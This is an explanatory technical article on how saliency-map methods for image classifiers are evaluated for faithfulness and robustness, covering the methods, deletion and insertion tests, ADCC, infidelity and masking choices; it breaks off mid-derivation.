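# How saliency maps are tested for faithfulness to a network's activations and for robustness to manipulation and noise

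## What a saliency map shows and what it means to test one

A saliency map is an image-sized grid of scores. Each score estimates how much one pixel or region of a picture mattered to an image classifier's output for one class. Viewers usually see the grid as a heatmap laid over the picture. Attribution map and sensitivity map are other names for it.

People mostly use these maps to check whether a network relies on sensible evidence. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, and their maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. The training pictures came from an image search in which 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added pictures of male nurses and female doctors, test accuracy rose from 82% to 90%.

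This only works if the map describes the network accurately. An inaccurate map can miss a shortcut the network uses or show one it doesn't use, and it may look as convincing as an accurate map. Researchers therefore test whether a map agrees with what the network computes (faithfulness) and whether it stays stable under changes that don't change the network's decision (robustness).

### From pixels to a class probability

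An image classifier turns pixel values into one probability per class. Most of the classifiers in this literature are convolutional neural networks, which process an image in layers. A convolutional layer slides small grids of learned weights over its input and outputs a weighted sum at each position. A ReLU, the function $\max(x, 0)$, then replaces negative sums with zero. Each resulting number is an activation. The activations from one grid form a feature map, or channel, so the output of a layer is a stack of feature maps. Early layers tend to detect edges and textures, while later layers tend to detect object parts.

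The last layer outputs one raw score per class, the logit $q_i$. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{q_i}}{\sum_j e^{q_j}}$$

The softmax denominator contains every logit, so the probability of "dog" can rise just because the logit of "cat" fell. For this reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, maximised the logit instead of the probability when they generated images for a class. Most of the methods below also start from the logit.

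Vision transformers instead cut the image into patches and represent each patch as a vector, called a token. Each layer mixes the tokens by attention, which takes weighted averages of them using weights computed from the tokens themselves. Many vision transformers add a class token, which collects information from the other tokens and is used to compute the logits.

### How the main methods compute a map

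The oldest method in common use is the input gradient. In a linear model, the size of a pixel's weight is a natural measure of its importance. A deep network is far from linear, but near any one image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the class logit $S_c$ with respect to the pixels. Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute derivative over the colour channels $k$ at each pixel:

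$$M_{ij} = \max_k \left| \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_{ijk}} \right|$$

The gradient can be computed in one backward pass through the network. But it measures what a tiny change to a pixel would do, which can differ a lot from what the pixel contributed. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. The function rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and is flat from there on. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, although only $x$ could have raised the output. Gradient times input, $x_i \, \partial S_c / \partial x_i$, is also zero there.

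Their own method, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ (often a black image) to the actual image $x$. Let $F$ be the network's output for the class, $\partial_i F$ its slope with respect to pixel $i$, and $\gamma(t) = (1-t)\,x' + t\,x$ the image a fraction $t$ of the way along the line. The score of pixel $i$ is then its total change times its average slope:

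$$IG_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \partial_i F\big(\gamma(t)\big)\, dt$$

In the example, the slope is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second, so the integral is ½ and the attribution is $2 \times ½ = 1$, which equals the change in the output. In general, the scores sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property known as completeness. The drawback is that the scores depend on the baseline. A pixel with the same value as the baseline scores zero regardless of how the network uses it, so with a black baseline, the pixels of a black ball on a white background always score zero.

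SmoothGrad deals with a different weakness, the speckle in gradient maps. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, followed the derivatives at a single pixel along a short path between two images that look identical to a person, and found that they swung sharply. Their remedy is to average the maps of $n$ noisy copies of the image:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{1}^{n} M_c\big(x + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)\big)$$

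Noise of 10–20% of the pixel range gave the best-looking maps, and they saw little change beyond 50 copies.

Two other methods alter the backward pass itself. Guided backpropagation, which Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Striving for Simplicity*, sets a value to zero at every ReLU where either the forward activation or the gradient coming back is negative. The maps are crisp, but they are no longer gradients of the logit. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the class score as a quantity to share out. Each unit $j$ passes its relevance $R_j$ down to the units $i$ that feed it, in proportion to what each one contributed:

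$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} R_j, \qquad z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$$

Grad-CAM stops at a late convolutional layer instead of going all the way back to the pixels. Selvaraju and colleagues give each feature map $A^k$ a weight, the mean gradient of the class logit $y^c$ over the $Z$ positions of that map, and then keep the positive part of the weighted sum:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

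The ReLU removes negative values because those regions probably belong to other classes. This leaves a coarse grid (14 × 14 for the VGG network used), which is then enlarged to the size of the image. Many CAM methods share this form. According to *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026), most of them differ in how they estimate the weights, which layer they take the feature maps from, and how they evaluate the result. For instance, HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own gradient without averaging first, and DiffGradCAM starts from differences between logits.

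Occlusion needs no gradients at all. It covers one patch at a time and records how far the class score falls. RISE (randomized input sampling for explanation) covers many random parts of the image at once. With $N$ random masks $m_n$ that each keep a pixel with probability $p$, the score of a pixel is the average class probability over the masks that left it visible:

$$M_{ij} \approx \frac{1}{pN}\sum_{n=1}^{N} p_c(x \odot m_n)\, m_n(i,j)$$

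Attention rollout produces saliency maps for vision transformers. For each layer $l$, it averages the attention weights over the layer's heads (the parallel attention computations) to get a matrix $A_l$. It then averages $A_l$ with the identity matrix, because each layer also copies its input forward, to get $\tilde{A}_l = \tfrac{1}{2}(A_l + I)$. The product of these matrices, $\tilde{A}_L \cdots \tilde{A}_1$, has a row for the class token, which contains a score for each patch. The calculation doesn't use the logits, so the map is the same for every class.

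### Four properties that come apart

Output faithfulness is how well the regions a map ranks highest match the regions whose removal most changes the network's output. Activation faithfulness is how well a map reflects the hidden activations that the network uses for its decision. In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) call this internal faithfulness and give it a strict definition, which requires the highlighted pixels to control the output through the same internal computation that produced the original prediction. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) similarly distinguishes an explanation that reproduces a model's outputs from one that matches its mechanism step by step. Plausibility is how sensible a map looks to a person. Robustness is how stable the map is under changes that leave the decision the same.

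It is tempting to assume that a map with one of these properties will have the rest. An invented case shows why it need not. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, describe how a car classifier can pick up on the highway in the background and not on the car. Take an extreme version, whose logit for "car" is

$$q = 10\max(L, R) - 5T$$

Here $L$ and $R$ are the activations of a road detector in the left and right halves of the picture, and $T$ is the activation of a tunnel detector, which outputs 1 when there is a dark rectangle in the sky. In a photograph of a car on a highway, $L = 1.00$, $R = 0.99$ and $T = 0$. The logit is therefore 10, and the car contributes nothing to it. We can test four maps of this photograph by blacking out the region that each one ranks first.

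| Region ranked first | Logit after blacking it out | Effect of faint noise on the map | The one property it has |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patch of sky | 5 | Jumps to another patch of sky | Output faithfulness |
| The left stretch of road | 9.9 | Jumps to the right stretch | Activation faithfulness |
| The bonnet of the car | 10 | Jumps to a wheel | Plausibility |
| A strip of grass at the lower edge | 10 | None | Robustness |

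The sky patch scores best on the removal test because the black rectangle activates a detector that was silent in the original picture. This seems to be the fault of the rectangle and not of the map, but the definition of output faithfulness does nothing to rule it out. The road map has the opposite problem. It marks the activation that set the logit, but removing the left stretch of road barely changes the logit because the right stretch then sets it instead.

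Real networks produce milder versions of this. Zhang and McMillan optimised a map directly for the insertion test, in which the evaluator restores pixels in ranked order and averages the class probability. On VGG16 with ImageNet photographs it scored 0.729, against 0.453 for Grad-CAM. But the partly restored images produced activations in the last convolutional block that lay far from those of the original image: the mean squared error was 3.619, against 0.573 for Grad-CAM++, a close relative of Grad-CAM. So the map controlled the output by some other internal route. (It also did worse than Grad-CAM when the evaluator deleted pixels, so even its output faithfulness was of a one-sided kind.)

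Plausibility misleads more easily because it is the only one of the four that anyone can judge by looking. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), the Grad-CAM++ maps closely covered the fingers, while the Grad-CAM maps covered the whole hand and some of the area around it. When the researchers showed the network only the Grad-CAM++ region, its confidence fell by an average of 97.4% over 200 test images, and they concluded that the network also uses the context around the fingers. Part of that drop may have occurred because a mostly erased picture is unusual input, but the broader maps still tested as more faithful, even though most people would surely prefer the tighter ones.

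### Why there is no answer key

A classifier's training data give the right class for each image but don't record which pixels the network should use or does use. Outlines drawn by people are a poor substitute because they show where the object is, and a map that highlights pixels outside the outline may accurately show that the network relies on the background. Sundararajan and colleagues mention a photograph of a cabbage butterfly in which their method also highlighted the leaf, and they see no reason to count that as a mistake.

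We can inspect every weight and multiplication in a network, but we can't simply read off a true saliency map, because the computation does not come as one number per pixel. There are several defensible ways to reduce it to that form, and they can disagree even on a función as simple as $\min(x_1, x_2)$. With $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$ and a baseline where both are zero, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, the smaller value. The Shapley–Shubik method, which switches the inputs on in every possible order and averages their effects, gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented Integrated Gradients, admit that preferring either result seems somewhat subjective. If a fully known function of two inputs has no agreed map, a network with 50,000 input pixels is unlikely to be easier.

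The word "faithful" is similarly vague. A common definition requires a map to be consistent with the model's internal decision mechanism, but *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (2021), following Jacovi and Goldberg, notes that "decision mechanism" has no standard definition and that there is no practical way to compare such mechanisms. Some formal requirements also conflict, so no method can fully satisfy all of them, even though each is reasonable. Sundararajan and colleagues require that two networks with identical outputs on all inputs get identical maps, however different they are inside. Anyone who cares about faithfulness to activations would want the maps to differ if the two networks compute their outputs differently.

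The remaining option is to pick a consequence that a good map should have and check for it. The result can be hard to interpret, as Sundararajan and colleagues explain. If scrambling the top-ranked pixels barely changes the class score, or scrambling pixels the map ranked low changes it, the method may have produced a bad map, the network may behave oddly, or the scrambled image may be so unlike the training images that the score means little. They could not think of an empirical test that separated these explanations, so they turned to axioms. Axioms avoid the problem of unfamiliar images, but they are useful only to people who accept them.

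Another approach is to use a more trusted method as the reference. Selvaraju and colleagues chose occlusion maps and computed rank correlations with them over 2,510 images. Grad-CAM reached 0.254 and guided backpropagation 0.168, and the researchers concluded that Grad-CAM is more faithful to the model. The ordering is informative, but 0.254 is a weak correlation. Occlusion is also a saliency method itself, which requires choosing a patch size and what to paint over the patch, so agreement with it is evidence of faithfulness only to the extent that occlusion is faithful.

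### Comparing two maps

Many tests come down to a comparison between two maps, say before and after a change to the image. Four measures are common.

Spearman rank correlation sorts the $n$ pixels of each map by score and compares the ranks. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of pixel $i$ and there are no ties, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Rank correlation between two saliency maps runs from −1 (reversed order) to 1 (same order). All ranks count equally, so the order of thousands of irrelevant background pixels can outweigh the order of the few that matter. Top-$k$ intersection avoids this by measuring only the share of the $k$ highest pixels that the two maps have in common. However, it ignores all other pixels, and it can fall to zero when a thin line shifts by a single pixel.

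Mean squared error, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (M_i - M'_i)^2$, compares the scores themselves. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares small windows $u$ and $v$ of the two maps by their means $\mu$, variances $\sigma^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{uv}$, and averages the results:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(u,v) = \frac{(2\mu_u\mu_v + C_1)(2\sigma_{uv} + C_2)}{(\mu_u^2 + \mu_v^2 + C_1)(\sigma_u^2 + \sigma_v^2 + C_2)}$$

The small constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ prevent division by zero. They also push the score towards 1 wherever both maps are nearly blank, which inflates the scores of sparse maps.

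These measures can give very different results for the same pair of maps. For the four-pixel maps (100, 3, 2, 1) and (100, 1, 2, 3), dividing each by its largest value, as plotting code often does, gives a mean squared error of 0.0002, which looks like near-perfect agreement. However, the Spearman correlation is only 0.2, and the top-1 intersection is 100% while the top-2 intersection is 50%. Gradient maps do contain a few such extreme pixels, and Smilkov and colleagues recommend capping them at about the 99th percentile to make the rest of the map visible. Capping the example maps at 3 before rescaling raises the mean squared error from 0.0002 to 0.22, with no change in the network or the saliency method.

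Whether a map keeps signs matters even more. A signed map distinguishes pixels that raise the logit from pixels that lower it, while an unsigned map keeps only the size of the effect. The maps (3, 1, −2, −4) and (−3, −1, 2, 4) have a Spearman correlation of −1, but their absolute values have a correlation of +1. Which treatment is better depends on the images. Smilkov and colleagues point out that in pictures of handwritten digits, where the digit is always white, a positive gradient is evidence for the class. In ordinary photographs, the sign can depend on whether an object is lighter or darker than its background, and they found that absolute values gave clearer maps.

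The same name can refer to different versions of a method. Smilkov and colleagues define SmoothGrad as an average of maps, which keeps any signs the maps have, whereas Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, define it as an average of absolute gradients. They also show that the signed average is the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the network, while the absolute average is not the gradient of any smoothed network. Grad-CAM is unsigned because of its ReLU, but *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, replaced the ReLU with absolute gradients when averaging maps over classes. The ReLU also affects comparisons between maps, because it sets many pixels to exactly zero and a rank correlation then depends on how the software breaks the ties.

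Differences in resolution can also make comparisons between saliency maps misleading. A 14 × 14 Grad-CAM map enlarged to 224 × 224 has 50,176 pixels but only 196 independent values, so the enlargement itself makes neighbouring pixels similar. This is part of the reason the map looks steadier than a pixel-level gradient map.

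## Removing pixels and measuring the change in the output

If a map ranks the parts of a picture correctly, removing the top-ranked parts should lower the class probability quickly. The standard test of output faithfulness measures how quickly. An evaluator divides the image into $n$ pixels or patches and sorts them by their scores in the map. They replace the top patch with something uninformative, such as black, run the network again and record the class probability. Then they replace the top two patches, the top three, and so on until nothing of the original is left. If $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ replacements and $f$ is the class probability, the result is the average height of the curve, usually called the area under it:

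$$\mathrm{Deletion} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} f\big(x^{(k)}\big)$$

A lower value is better. Suppose a score of 1 is the sum of contributions of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 from four patches. The table gives the score that remains after each step.

| Order of removal | 1 removed | 2 removed | 3 removed | 4 removed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (0.5 first) | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.1875 |
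| Reverse (0.05 first) | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5625 |

A random order gives 0.375 on average. Software that computes the area with the trapezoid rule also counts half of the starting value, so it gives 0.3125 and 0.6875 for the same two curves. Some studies also stop early, after 3.6%, 30% or 50% of the pixels, according to *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023). Because of these differences, deletion scores from different papers are rarely comparable.

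This result depends only on the order of the patches, so a map with the scores (100, 3, 2, 1) also gets 0.1875 here, although it greatly overstates the importance of the first patch.

### From flipped digits to photographs

The test began as pixel flipping. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, applied it to a network that classifies handwritten digits. Nearly every pixel in these images is either black (1) or white (−1), so they could remove a pixel by multiplying its value by −1. The prediction for the correct digit fell sharply when they flipped the pixels that LRP scored highest, but very slowly when they flipped pixels with scores near zero.

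They also flipped only the high-scoring pixels outside the digit, and the prediction again fell fast, so the network was using the blank areas. For example, the gap on the left side of a 3 is evidence that it isn't an 8, and flipping the top-ranked pixels of a 3 turned it into an 8. Flipping can therefore add the missing strokes of another digit as well as remove evidence for the original one.

Photographs have no natural opposite for each pixel. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, therefore replaced 9 × 9 regions with random colours. They named the order "most relevant first", or MoRF, and measured the area over the curve instead of under it:

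$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\Big\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f\big(x^{(0)}\big) - f\big(x^{(k)}\big) \Big\rangle$$

The angle brackets stand for an average over images, $L$ is the number of regions removed, and a higher value is better. In the four-patch example, the correct order gets 0.65 and the reverse order gets 0.35. Samek and colleagues removed 100 regions, which is 15.7% of the image, so the order of the rest had no effect on the result. Ignoring that order seems reasonable if people only look at the bright parts of a map.

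Samek and colleagues found that LRP had the highest AOPC on all three of their datasets, with 5,040 images from each. Several of them had also invented LRP. With the same network, input gradients did worse than a random order on SUN397, a dataset of scenes, but initially better than random on MIT Places, another scene dataset. They suggest that this is because the network was trained on MIT Places, and its gradients are less meaningful on images unlike its training data. They also found that AOPC rose as a network became more accurate during training. A high AOPC can therefore reflect a good network as well as a good map, so methods need to be compared on the same network and the same images.

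Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, gave the test its most common present form, which has two parts. Deletion sets the top-ranked pixels to a constant value. Insertion starts with a heavily blurred copy of the image, restores the original pixels in ranked order, and again averages the class probability, but here higher is better. They preferred a blurred start because a constant canvas can create false evidence: an oval region on a plain background may look like a balloon to the network. They didn't use blur for deletion because a good classifier can often guess a small blurred area from its surroundings. (How much this choice matters is the subject of the next section.)

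On ResNet50, RISE scored 0.108 for deletion and 0.727 for insertion, compared with 0.123 and 0.677 for Grad-CAM. RISE benefits from building its maps by blacking out parts of the image and recording the class probability, which is very close to what the test does.

Insertion is closely related to removal in the order "least relevant first", or LeRF. Placing the top $k$ patches on a canvas produces the same image as removing the other $n-k$ patches from the original, as long as the filling is the same. The insertion curve is then the LeRF curve read backwards. A good map should have a low MoRF curve and a high LeRF curve, and Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, combine the two into one score, the symmetric relevance gain. It is the area between the curves:

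$$\mathrm{SRG} = \mathrm{AUC}_{\mathrm{LeRF}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\mathrm{MoRF}}$$

In the four-patch example the difference is 0.5625 − 0.1875 = 0.375, and a random order scores zero on average. The subtraction makes scores from different fillings easier to compare, because the filling also changes how fast the curve falls under a random order.

### When one patch can replace another

Because the patches' contributions add up in the four-patch example, deletion and insertion always give consistent results. Removing a set of patches lowers the score by the same amount that adding them to the empty canvas would raise it. The insertion score is therefore always 1 minus the deletion score (0.8125 for the correct order).

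A network might need only one of two identical patches, A and B, and ignore patches C and D. Removing either A or B alone doesn't change the output, because the other is still there. An occlusion map, which is made by covering one patch at a time, would therefore give both a score of zero, even though they are the only evidence the network uses. Removing patches cumulatively avoids this problem, because the output falls once both A and B are gone.

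But the cumulative tests have a problem of their own. The next table compares this network with one that needs both A and B.

| Ranking | Deletion, one is enough | Insertion, one is enough | Deletion, both needed | Insertion, both needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| A, C, D, B | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| C, D, A, B | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The ranking A, C, D, B puts one of the two relevant patches last. If the network needs only one of them, this ranking gets the best possible insertion score and the worst possible deletion score. If it needs both, the scores are reversed. A map can do well on one test and badly on the other because deletion measures how quickly removing the top-ranked patches breaks the evidence, while insertion measures how quickly adding them supplies enough of it.

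### Why Integrated Gradients does well on deletion and badly on insertion

This happens with real networks too. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) reports the following scores on ImageNet photographs. XRAI is a method that scores whole regions instead of single pixels.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.014 | 0.28 |
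| Integrated Gradients | 0.029 | 0.27 |
| RISE | 0.044 | 0.50 |
| XRAI | 0.086 | 0.40 |

Integrated Gradients has a better deletion score than RISE, but its insertion score is little more than half of RISE's. XRAI has the worst deletion score of the four methods and the second-best insertion score.

The likely reason is that Integrated Gradients gives its highest scores to scattered single pixels. Changing a few of them can badly disrupt the network's output while leaving the object easy to see. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), the class score fell fastest at first under Integrated Gradients and then stalled. The picture still looked almost intact after 10% of the pixels had been removed. The review attributes the early drop to an adversarial effect, meaning that small, well-placed changes disrupted the network's output. This effect didn't appear with occlusion or LRP.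 Scattered pixels are of little use for insertion, because scattered dots on a blank image don't form a recognizable object.

*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) describes the same trade-off within a single method, which scores the cells of a grid laid over the image. A finer grid gave sharper maps that did better on deletion, while a coarser grid gave more spread-out maps that did better on insertion. In *Look at the Variance!* (2021), gradient times input scored below a random order on insertion for three of four networks.

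Both papers argue that deletion is the better test because its most influential steps are the first ones, where the image is still close to the original, whereas the first steps of insertion are close to an arbitrary blank image. This is a fair point about unfamiliar inputs, but it doesn't address the adversarial effect, which also occurs close to the original image. Preferring deletion also favors the method each paper introduces, since both methods compare less well with RISE on insertion.

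Reporting both the MoRF and LeRF scores is safer than choosing one. The ranking of Integrated Gradients also depends on how the removed pixels are filled in. Blücher and colleagues compared it with LRP and plain gradients, and it came first under MoRF and last under LeRF when they filled the gaps from random training images. When an image generator filled the gaps instead, the two ranks swapped.

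### Average drop and ADCC

Average drop is common in papers on CAM methods and needs only one extra run of the network per image. The evaluator multiplies the image by its map, so that low-scoring areas go dark, and measures how much confidence the network loses. If $y$ is the class score for the full image and $o$ the score for the darkened one, then

$$\mathrm{Drop} = \frac{\max(0,\; y - o)}{y} \times 100$$

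and the result is averaged over images, with lower values being better. A companion measure, average increase, is the percentage of images for which $o$ is higher than $y$.

A map can do well on this measure by highlighting everything. Suppose that dimming a patch in the four-patch example lowers its contribution in proportion. Dimming the patches according to the correct map, scaled to (1, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1), lowers the score by 27%, while a map of all ones leaves the score unchanged.

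In *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021) showed that a useless map can get a good average drop score. Their deliberately useless method, Fake-CAM, produces a map that is 1 everywhere except in the top-left corner. On the VGG-16 network its average drop was 0.15%, compared with 66.42% for Grad-CAM and 26.13% for Score-CAM, which weights each feature map by its measured effect on the network's confidence (lower is better). Fake-CAM did worse than Grad-CAM on deletion (0.329 against 0.111, where lower is better) but better on insertion (0.357 against 0.196, where higher is better). Nearly all pixels in Fake-CAM's map have the same value, so their removal order presumably came from the way the software sorts ties.

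Their remedy is a score called ADCC, which combines average drop with two other quantities. Coherency is the correlation between the map of the original image and the map of the darkened image, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Complexity is the total of the map's scores as a share of the maximum. ADCC is the harmonic mean of the three, with complexity and drop (as fractions) turned round so that higher is better:

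$$\mathrm{ADCC} = 3\left(\frac{1}{\mathrm{Coherency}} + \frac{1}{1-\mathrm{Complexity}} + \frac{1}{1-\mathrm{Drop}}\right)^{-1}$$

ADCC is a harmonic mean, so it is close to zero whenever one of its components is. Fake-CAM's complexity of 100% brings one component close to zero, and its ADCC is 0.01 out of 100, compared with 53.52 for Grad-CAM and 81.66 for Score-CAM.

ADCC stops this trick, but it doesn't measure only faithfulness. On ResNeXt-50, Grad-CAM's average drop was four times as large as Score-CAM's, but its ADCC was slightly higher (76.09 against 75.38) because its maps were smaller. If a network uses most of the picture, a small map is wrong, but ADCC still favours it. Coherency has a similar weakness, because a method that drew the same disc in the centre of every picture would be perfectly coherent without using the network at all.

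### Infidelity

The tests above either ignore the size of the scores or use it only to dim the image. Infidelity checks the sizes directly. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, treat a map $\Phi$ as a set of predictions about what will happen when the image changes. They subtract a random change $I$ from the image $x$, add up the map's scores weighted by that change to get the predicted drop, and compare this with the actual drop:

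$$\mathrm{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(I^{\top}\Phi - (f(x) - f(x-I))\big)^2\Big]$$

A lower infidelity is better. In the four-patch example, let each patch have the value 1 and let $I$ remove one patch at random. The correct map has an infidelity of 0. The map (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) ranks the patches in the same order as the correct map, so its deletion score is perfect, but its infidelity is 0.00375. Doubling every score in the correct map raises its infidelity to about 0.09.

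The formula multiplies the map by the change, so the map should contain scores per unit of change, as a gradient does. Gradient times input already includes this multiplication. Because the measure is sensitive to scale, Yeh and colleagues advise comparing the two kinds of map separately.

They also worked out which map gets the lowest possible infidelity. Provided that the matrix $\mathbb{E}[II^{\top}]$ is invertible, it is

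$$\Phi^{*} = \mathbb{E}\big[II^{\top}\big]^{-1}\, \mathbb{E}\big[I\,(f(x)-f(x-I))\big]$$

Finding the map with the lowest infidelity is an ordinary least-squares regression of the drops in output on the changes to the image, so the best map depends on which changes the evaluator chooses. For tiny changes to single pixels, the best map is the gradient. If each change removes one whole pixel, the best map multiplied by the image is the occlusion map. With a certain distribution over sets of pixels, the result is the scores of the Shapley–Shubik method. An infidelity score therefore means little unless the paper explains why the chosen changes are relevant. For images, Yeh and colleagues suggest removing square patches, because the neighbours of a single missing pixel still carry most of its information.

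The two identical patches are a problem for infidelity too. If the test removes only one patch at a time, a map of zeros has a perfect infidelity of 0. If it removes A, B, or both equally often, the best possible map gives each patch ⅓ and still has an infidelity of about 0.11, because one number per patch can't represent the fact that either patch alone is enough to maintain the output.

### Methods that optimise the scores

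Papers that introduce a saliency method often use a removal test to show that it beats others. Some recent methods optimise the test score itself. Deletion and insertion scores are hard to optimise directly because they depend on sorting, which has no useful gradient. A small change to a map usually leaves the order unchanged, but sometimes changes it abruptly. In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) replace the sorting with a smooth approximation, in which a region can belong partly to one rank and partly to another. This lets them train a second network, called AHA, to produce maps with low deletion and high insertion scores.

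On a vision transformer, AHA scored 0.138 on deletion and 0.611 on insertion, compared with 0.186 and 0.554 for Integrated Gradients. After three more training steps on each test image, its scores were 0.122 and 0.649.

A score is weaker evidence of faithfulness once a method has been optimised for it. Agreement with the network is normally the most natural explanation for a good deletion score, but a method optimised for that score may instead have learned to exploit the test. For example, the insertion-optimised map of Zhang and McMillan, described earlier, raised the output through internal activations unlike those of the original image. Schinagl and colleagues warn that training on single pixels could exploit fine artefacts and the weaknesses of the particular network. To reduce this risk, they train on grids of larger regions and keep changing the grid's size and position.

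The gains may also disappear when the test changes. Metric-Driven Attributions (MDA) searches for the best-scoring map for each picture. Schinagl and colleagues compared it with TIS, which measures the effect of removing sets of patches and doesn't optimise the scores. On MDA's own version of the test, the difference between insertion and deletion was 0.624 for MDA and 0.565 for TIS. When they filled the gaps in the same 5,000 pictures with noisy interpolation, TIS scored higher, with a difference between LeRF and MoRF of 0.543 against 0.498 for MDA. AHA still had a small lead on this second test, at 0.555. This suggests that what it learned isn't specific to one way of filling the gaps, although the second test is still a removal test.

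In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) optimise for ten measures at once, including deletion, insertion, AOPC and a version of infidelity based on correlation. They collect maps from existing methods, discard those that do badly on any of the ten, and train a network on the rest, with an additional loss that rewards agreement between a map's scores and changes in the output. When evaluated with the same ten measures, DeepFaith had the best average rank on every task, which is unsurprising given how it was trained.

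They also offer a theoretical defence by proving that one map is optimal on all ten measures. However, the proof assumes that some map's summed scores correctly order every set of patches by the effect of removing that set, and such a map need not exist. Suppose a network needs to see a wheel and a headlight, and a picture has two identical wheels and two identical headlights, each in its own patch. Removing both wheels destroys the network's score, as does removing both headlights, but removing one of each does nothing. The summed map scores must therefore be higher for the two wheels than for any pair of one wheel and one headlight, and the same goes for the two headlights. This is impossible, because two separate wheel-and-headlight pairs contain the same four patches as the two wheels and two headlights, so their totals must be equal.

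Researchers can also optimise the classifier instead of the map. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* adds differentiable versions of the insertion and deletion scores to the classifier's training objective. Because this training changes the network, better scores don't show whether the original network's maps were faithful.

Optimising deletion and insertion scores can still produce a correct saliency map. Schinagl and colleagues fine-tuned a classifier on pictures in which a small white circle accompanied every pair of sunglasses, and its accuracy on such pictures rose to 100%. AHA had been trained on the original classifier, and at first its maps highlighted the usual features of sunglasses. After a few steps of optimising deletion and insertion on the fine-tuned classifier, the maps shown in the paper highlighted the circle instead.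 This is better evidence for AHA than its deletion score, because the researchers had added the circle themselves and knew what the map should highlight.

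## How the choice of replacement pixels changes the result

Every removal test needs a masking operator, a rule for replacing removed pixels. The usual choice is a constant colour, such as black or the average colour of the dataset. A constant colour can distort the result because the altered image differs from those the network was trained on and the shape of the masked area can reveal the class.

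In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 network fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. But new networks trained on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The altered pictures therefore still contained most of the information needed to recognise the objects, and the original network failed mainly because it had not been trained on such pictures.

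In a deletion test, this kind of failure improves the score of whichever map was used to select the pixels. Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper ran the test on 15 combinations of dataset and network in *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (2024). A map of random numbers averaged a deletion score of 0.302, slightly better than Grad-CAM's 0.310.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) illustrate the leak through the shape of the gap in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. Suppose a classifier has to tell whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map marks the object, so the removed patch covers it, but the patch's position still reveals the answer. To measure the leak in real masks, they trained a network on the masks alone, which show where the selected pixels are but not what they contain. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in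 ten classes, this network reached almost 80% accuracy with masks from a SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full pictures.

Rong and colleagues split the class information in an altered picture $x'$ into three terms, where $C$ is the class, $M$ is the mask and $I$ is mutual information (how much one quantity reveals about another):

$$I(x';C) = I(x';C \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x')$$

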